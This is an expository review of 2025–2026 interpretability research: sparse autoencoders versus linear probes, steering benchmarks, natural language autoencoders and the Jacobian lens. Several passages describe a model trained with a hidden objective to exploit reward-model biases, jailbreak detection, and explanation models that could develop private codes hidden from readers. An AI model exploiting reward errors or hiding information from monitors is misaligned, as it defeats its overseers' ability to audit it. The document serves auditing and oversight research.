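To show that the data determine the features at all, Chen and colleagues assume that any two features rarely occur together. With 10,000 features, this means that when one feature occurs, any other given feature must accompany it far less than 1% of the time. "Starts with S" accompanies "short" every time, so their theorem does not cover the hierarchies that cause absorption.

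The failures of SAEs are still only weak evidence that no true set of features exists. The artificial data was built from true features, yet SAEs absorbed some, missed others, and found different features with different seeds. We would therefore expect an imperfect method to show the same faults in a language model, whether or not the model has a definite set of features. In Bushnaq's parameter decomposition, the number of working pieces hardly grew as more became available, which is some reason to think that a small model might have such a set. But better training would not solve the problem of circular features, because a list of single directions is the wrong description of a circle.

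The evidence is stronger against treating any existing dictionary as the true set of features. Reconstruction error and label scores can both look good when the latents are wrong. Comparing runs with different seeds can expose a latent that arose by chance, but not a bias that all the runs share. A latent that recurs and has the predicted effect when researchers ablate it is still good evidence that the model uses something close to its direction. Failing to find a latent is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the feature, so a search of a current dictionary that finds no latent for deception cannot establish that the model has no such feature. This matters for the hope, mentioned by Paulo and Belrose, that a complete list of features might allow researchers to verify that a model will never lie.

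## 2025–2026: comparing learned features with simpler methods

A dictionary may help with a task even if it only approximates a model's own features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in March 2025 that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make it possible to do something that older methods could not. In 2025 and 2026 several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering the model towards them.

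### What a linear probe does

In detection, the usual alternative to an SAE is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on them and record the activation *x* at one layer. They then fit a vector *w* and a number *b* so that

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

is high for the texts with the concept and low for the others.

An SAE latent also reads one direction of *x*, but that direction was fixed earlier, when the SAE was trained for sparse reconstruction without any information about the target. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups of texts, and it can also use parts of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. The probe should therefore do better when the target is known and there are plenty of examples.

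A probe with many weights can overfit when there are few labelled examples. A probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so with only 20 labelled texts, many settings of those weights will separate the texts perfectly, including some that rely on chance patterns in the sample. A probe that reads 16 latents has only 16 weights, and it should do better on new text if one of those latents matches the concept.

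### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries and read the activations at the last token of each text. They built the SAE probes from the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including the linear probe, trained on the raw activations.

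They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

With 113 tasks, some SAE probes would beat the other methods by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

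The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels, which made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured the SAEs. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also often did worse than the linear probe on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

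An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, where Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted this method on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the baselines were still reading only one token. The team therefore built a probe that also reads the whole text, using two learned vectors *q* and *v*:

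score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + a₃(x₃ · v) + …

Each weight *a* depends on the dot product of that token's activation with *q*, and the weights sum to 1. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

The comparison was not perfectly balanced because the baselines included five types of classifier and the SAE probes only one. But a better SAE might not have changed the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and the newer ones were not significantly better. They also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage on such tasks.

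### Harmful requests

The DeepMind team studied one task in more depth, which was detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The team also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. For the main test, they used request sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

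The linear probe was nearly perfect even there, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latent failed to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new requests from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up quirks of the training data.

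The researchers also gave the SAEs extra training on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions did almost as well on familiar data as one trained on the original activations, but its AUC was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had therefore lost information needed for the task.

The comparison understates the value of SAEs in one respect. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was a latent for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues from the data, which presumably also made the linear probe more reliable on new data. They still gave basic SAE research lower priority afterwards, citing the result of the comparison, other failures and the known faults of SAEs.

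The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, because the concept in the data may not be a simple combination of a few features. The failure would then be evidence against relying on few concepts in classifiers, whatever method supplies them. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the labels and exclude latents that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the drop in AUC from familiar to unfamiliar data.

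The objection weakens the result as evidence about whether latents match the model's features. It matters less to someone who wants to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe does that better and takes less compute.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the methods that needed training received 72 of these and 72 texts that did not express it.

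The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, gets its direction by subtracting the average activation on the texts without the concept from the average on the texts with it. A judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

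and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method cannot score well by repeating the concept endlessly.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
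| SAE latent, chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In detection, the SAEs did worse than other methods mostly because of how the latents were chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the example texts to choose each latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to that of the best methods. The task may also have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

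The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered the model worse than the SAE latents did. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept does not necessarily make the model express it.

The design of the comparison affected the SAEs' results. The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, so each concept had a candidate latent, but the results depended on the accuracy of those labels. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base version. Prompting had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

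### Choosing latents that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. One latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another, whose decoder vector promotes "hair", can make the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

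To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most. They then amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. The latent's output score is essentially

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

This takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. Latents with high output scores are mostly in later layers and rarely fire on the tokens they promote.

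| Gemma 2 9B, steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selection clearly helps, but it explains only part of the improvement over AxBench. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain appeared before any selection, perhaps because Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge. They did not rerun the other methods under these conditions. Dropping low-scoring latents also drops their concepts, so the SAE average covers only concepts whose latents scored well, while the other methods' averages cover every concept.

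In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also changed the labels. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. With tags from several of the sites, steering performed about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, so better labels can account for much of the improvement. But this comparison also uses selected concepts, and prompting scores rose on those concepts too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a form of controlled damage and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

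Both replies show that a dictionary contains latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for whatever concept a user wants. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that ranking latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour misses some good ones, since latents whose directions are close to a probe's steer about equally well.

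*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering on an easily defined concept, the language of the answer, using 70 parallel questions in each of 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 on SAE latents, on a measure that combines the right language with a relevant answer. The two results come from different layers, 20 and 25, because the available layers and the selected settings differed. The residual-stream procedure therefore did better as a whole, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with the SAE. The simpler procedure is still the obvious choice for getting answers in Finnish, for example, because examples of Finnish are easy to find.

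### Do better labels mean better steering?

Researchers who choose between SAE designs often rely on label scores, in the hope that a more interpretable dictionary will also be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs for three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how well labels predicted the latents' firing and how well the latents steered, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient. Ignoring ties, this is

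(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The correlation was 0.298, which means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with better labels is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents, and there was no clear sign of it in those with 160 or more.

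Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting by Arad's output score. Among the selected latents, steering scores no longer correlated with label quality, which is less surprising given that most labels describe only inputs.

### How reliable are the SAE benchmarks?

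SAEBench tests SAEs on several uses. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its tests. To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean.

| Test | What it measures | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | How well a single latent classifies texts, for example by language | 1.2% |
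| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | The same, on the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Automatic labels | Whether a label predicts when its latent fires | 0.5% |
| RAVEL, separation score | Whether edits change one fact about something and leave related facts alone | 0.2% |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing 10 latents takes an unwanted clue, such as gender, out of a classifier | 4.4% |
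| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 50 latents for one class harms that class's probe more than others | 23% |

The last two tests have a worse problem than noise, because when they removed 500 latents, their scores fell as the SAE trained, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal when the test removed many latents. Chanin recommends against using either test.

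Repeatable tests can still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each and computed 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Small improvements from one SAE design to the next may therefore be noise. The gap between SAEs and prompting in AxBench is much larger than this noise, although the noise was measured on other tests.

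### Searching without a known target

The methods that beat SAEs all need a target concept specified in advance. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. On this view, the negative results come mostly from testing SAEs on tasks where the concept is already known.

The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences labelled grammatical. The majority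 vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels for 25% of a sample of sentences.

Linear probes could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran the first task's probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most to punctuation. The second task's probe also flagged mislabelled sentences. However, the researchers ran these checks after learning from the latents what to look for, so the results don't show that people would have made the discoveries using probes alone.

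The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 was closer to a real search. Teams investigated a language model without knowing what its hidden objective was. Three of the four teams found it, using SAEs along with attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning, was also a good baseline. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but it doesn't establish that the teams needed them.

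Whether the target is known therefore explains only part of the results. The distinction fits the detection contests well, but the linear probe in AxBench had a known target and labelled examples and still steered worse than the SAE latents. SAEs have also succeeded on another known target. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which removing SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Labelled data was scarce in that case, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the concept was simple enough for an SAE to capture easily. Results also depend on whether labelled examples are available and whether the SAE has a suitable latent.

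Marks puts the most weight on an intermediate case, in which people know what they want to remove but cannot collect data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers read the labels of the latents the classifier relied on and removed those about gender, without needing examples in which gender did not predict profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought the approach could help where no such shortcut exists. One reply was that such cases may be rare in practice, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead.

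For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a well-tuned probe or a direct steering direction before turning to an SAE dictionary. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for unknown targets. Researchers would need to set several hidden problems, have some teams use SAEs and others only simpler tools, and count what each team found.

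## 2024–2026: translating activations directly into words

Someone who doesn't know what to look for in an activation can read the labels of its active latents, but this requires a trained dictionary and an accurate label for each latent. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that skip the latents and turn the activation directly into words.

### Asking about an activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use the model under study to interpret its own activations. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. In Patchscopes, this prompt can be a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation in place of the question mark. If the activation represents a particular word, the model should continue the pattern with that word.

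This requires no training, but models that have learned to read activations do much better. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations from conversations in which an instruction reveals the answer. For example, if the instruction is to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the answer to a question about how the assistant engages the user should mention paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles and found that they gave better answers if they first learned to reproduce the text around an activation.

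Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the main limit of these models is their need for training questions with known answers. Researchers can easily find out what language a text is in, but not what a model has inferred about its user without stating it, so an oracle has to generalise from the first kind of question to the second. An oracle can also use details in the question to invent an answer. When the researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, given an activation from an answer about electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant reason about memorable brand names.

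### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaced the known answers with a test that works for any activation. If a description captures what an activation contains, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method.

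An NLA has two parts. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation *h* in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads only these passages, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Both parts train to minimise

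loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. Suppose the average activation then has length 0.6. Always guessing this average gives a mean squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the NLA's error is 0.16, the fraction of variance explained is

1 − 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.75

A fresh copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense, so the team began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and described the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, an NLA typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Opus had seen only the text, so the verbaliser at first imitated another model's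 guesses about what an activation contains.

The two parts then trained together. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression from the descriptions to the activations. The verbaliser learned by reinforcement, because it affects the loss only through its choice of words, and no gradient passes through that choice. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor's error on each description sets that description's reward. If four descriptions give errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, training makes the second more likely and the third less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start version helps keep the text readable.

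The fraction of variance explained grew roughly logarithmically with training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs for three Claude models.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The team checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly. The verbaliser could also copy the original text, since a model that reads the same text will compute much the same activation. It sometimes quotes sentences, but its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, which is shorter than the training texts.

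### Editing an explanation

To test whether the explanations have anything to do with the model's behaviour, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering direction:

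Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

They added Δ to the activation at the line break only. When they steered strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the direction might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" appears in an answer, so this is better evidence that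 the explanation captured something the model used to decide. However, the behaviour is fragile and apparently does not occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### Russian replies and a hidden objective

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even before that word. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations named the language of the reply long before it began and hardly ever named any other.

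This suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing published case because the explanations led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model.

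Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reran the 2025 auditing game, this time with an AI agent as the investigator. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. To win, the agent had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

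Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the target model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE in this comparison. Both trained on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented documents. An auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from a copy, so this advantage is realistic. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured NLAs. The results depended on the choice of layer, as explanations from NLAs for a later layer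 mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Even with the right layer, the agents failed at least 85% of the time.

### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, or invented details presented as fact. The explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention.

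Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers therefore read explanations for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other means. They could check only claims about the text, and invented claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

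The team found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same with further training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this independently on the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and on three more that they trained with the same method.

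| Released NLA | Picks the true continuation out of ten | Claims the source text doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

For the first column, a language model that saw only the explanation had to identify how the original text continued. The explanations therefore contain a great deal of information about the text, even though the text does not support most of their claims. The second column includes every claim that the text neither states nor implies, so it is not a rate of false claims. For example, a correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported.

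But some of the claims are plainly false. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames resemble the real one, which suggests how a false detail can help, since something that sounds like "Grizzell" may be enough for the reconstructor.

In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. A combined index of the two correlated with the variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96. Anthropic found a flat rate instead, a difference that may be due to the studies' different models and definitions of a faulty claim. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

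### Good reconstruction and true explanations

Part of the reason lies in the loss, which can fail to reward accurate information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor can do no better than before. In general, if the activations that fit an explanation have the average μ, the lowest possible error with a reconstruction of length 1 is

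2 − 2‖μ‖

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. For example, if the activation points right and the noise moves it to (0.6, 0.6), right and up are equally plausible, and the explanation "horizontal" shows that right is correct. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. It can still reward a false detail if that detail helps predict the activation.

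An explanation can also identify the right activation without describing it well, a distinction reflected in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, whose explanations identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbaliser. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

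*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter test for private codes, giving the explanations to a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbaliser. Paraphrasing might miss some codes. If the verbaliser and its reconstructor came to use jackets as a sign of informal writing, the jacket would survive a translation into French. A separately trained reconstructor would not have learned this convention, so it would reconstruct the activations less accurately. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their explanations were, so at least some of an explanation's content must depend on the training procedure instead of the activation.

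A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks with known answers. In one set of tests, Qwen had to infer a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. Across 32 wordings of the request, it was nearly always more accurate when given NLA explanations of four to eight activations than when given the text itself. The explanations therefore brought out information that was in the model's activations but missing from its answers when it was asked directly.

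Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mental calculation, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that improves reconstruction more. Performance on another test, identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, barely improved after the early gains. They cite a study in which explanations from several methods, including NLAs, did not help predict how editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

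For the last 50 training steps, a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When the judge was used throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims about the text, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's thinking also became more reliable.

### The Jacobian lens

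A second method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the older logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate layer's activation by W_U, the matrix that produces the model's token scores. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents things in the same way as the final layer, and it often gives meaningless results in earlier layers.

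The J-lens first works out how a small change in the intermediate activation would affect the last layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of such effects, with each entry giving the change in one number of the output per unit change in one number of the input. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions *t* in each, and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. The Jacobian for a single prompt would mix a concept's usual effect with the use the model makes of it in that prompt. Averaging keeps what is common to many contexts. Including later positions means that the lens can find words the model might say at some point, not only the next one. The readout for an activation is

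softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Ignoring the normalisation, suppose activations have two dimensions and W_U gives "cat" the direction (1, 0) and "dog" the direction (0, 1). The logit lens decodes the activation (1, 0) as "cat". If J_ℓ has the rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2), it turns this activation into (0.1, 0.8), so the J-lens decodes it as "dog".

We can also multiply the two matrices first. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in layer ℓ that belongs to one token, and here the direction for "dog" is (0.8, 0.2). Every token in the vocabulary gets a direction, and the token itself serves as the label, whereas researchers have to label an SAE's latents afterwards. The J-lens labels are output-centred. (They can also be used to label neurons by their output vectors.)

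When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, 21 came first in the readout at one layer, 42 about eight layers later (with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100), and 49 only in the last few layers. The tuned lens, another older method, fits each layer's map so that the readout matches the model's final prediction, and it tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the answer too early. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found these concepts more reliably than either older lens.

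### Swapping one concept for another

A concept in the readout might have no effect on the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two token directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the two directions were perpendicular and had length 1, an activation

3 × "spider" + 0.5 × "ant" + everything else

would become

0.5 × "spider" + 3 × "ant" + everything else.

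Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", for another animal changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

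Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers directly, such as 8 for 6. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the "8" direction, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had worked out the answer.

The model can use the same direction for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the readout, as small numbers typically were. The model may represent these concepts in directions that do not match any single token.

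### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens covers only a small part of an activation. At any one position, about 25 token directions are active above chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variance, compared with at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. This small part has a disproportionate effect on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues split representations of intermediate concepts into a component of 25 token directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small component for that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

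Other tasks hardly depend on it. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not stop it from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish. The same swap did change its answer, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, when it had to name a famous author in the passage's language. A harmful habit that works as automatically as continuing the passage could escape the lens, so a readout without suspicious words cannot show that a model is harmless.

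The lens is also limited to single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" consists of more than one token, so the lens shows only "black" and other fragments. Its output is a list, which doesn't show how the words relate to one another. The team tried two extensions for longer expressions. One builds a direction for a word from passages that lead up to it. The other trains a model to propose phrases, which makes it more like an NLA and requires much more compute.

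In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether these layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails to read them. *R-lens*, a post that presents a modified version of the lens, gives evidence that the original lens was at least part of the cause. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, and errors can build up along the way. Without changing how the model runs, the R-lens treats some factors in this calculation as constants, such as the divisor in each normalisation step, and divides the effect evenly between the two branches of a gated neuron.

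With this change, the concept "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. In nearly all the tested models, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, and its advantage grew with model size.

In October 2026, Anthropic described another version, the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so the J++ lens groups similar activations and computes a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines the groups using learned weights, which mostly discard those that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. The J++ lens still has only one matrix per layer. It found intermediate concepts more reliably than the other two versions.

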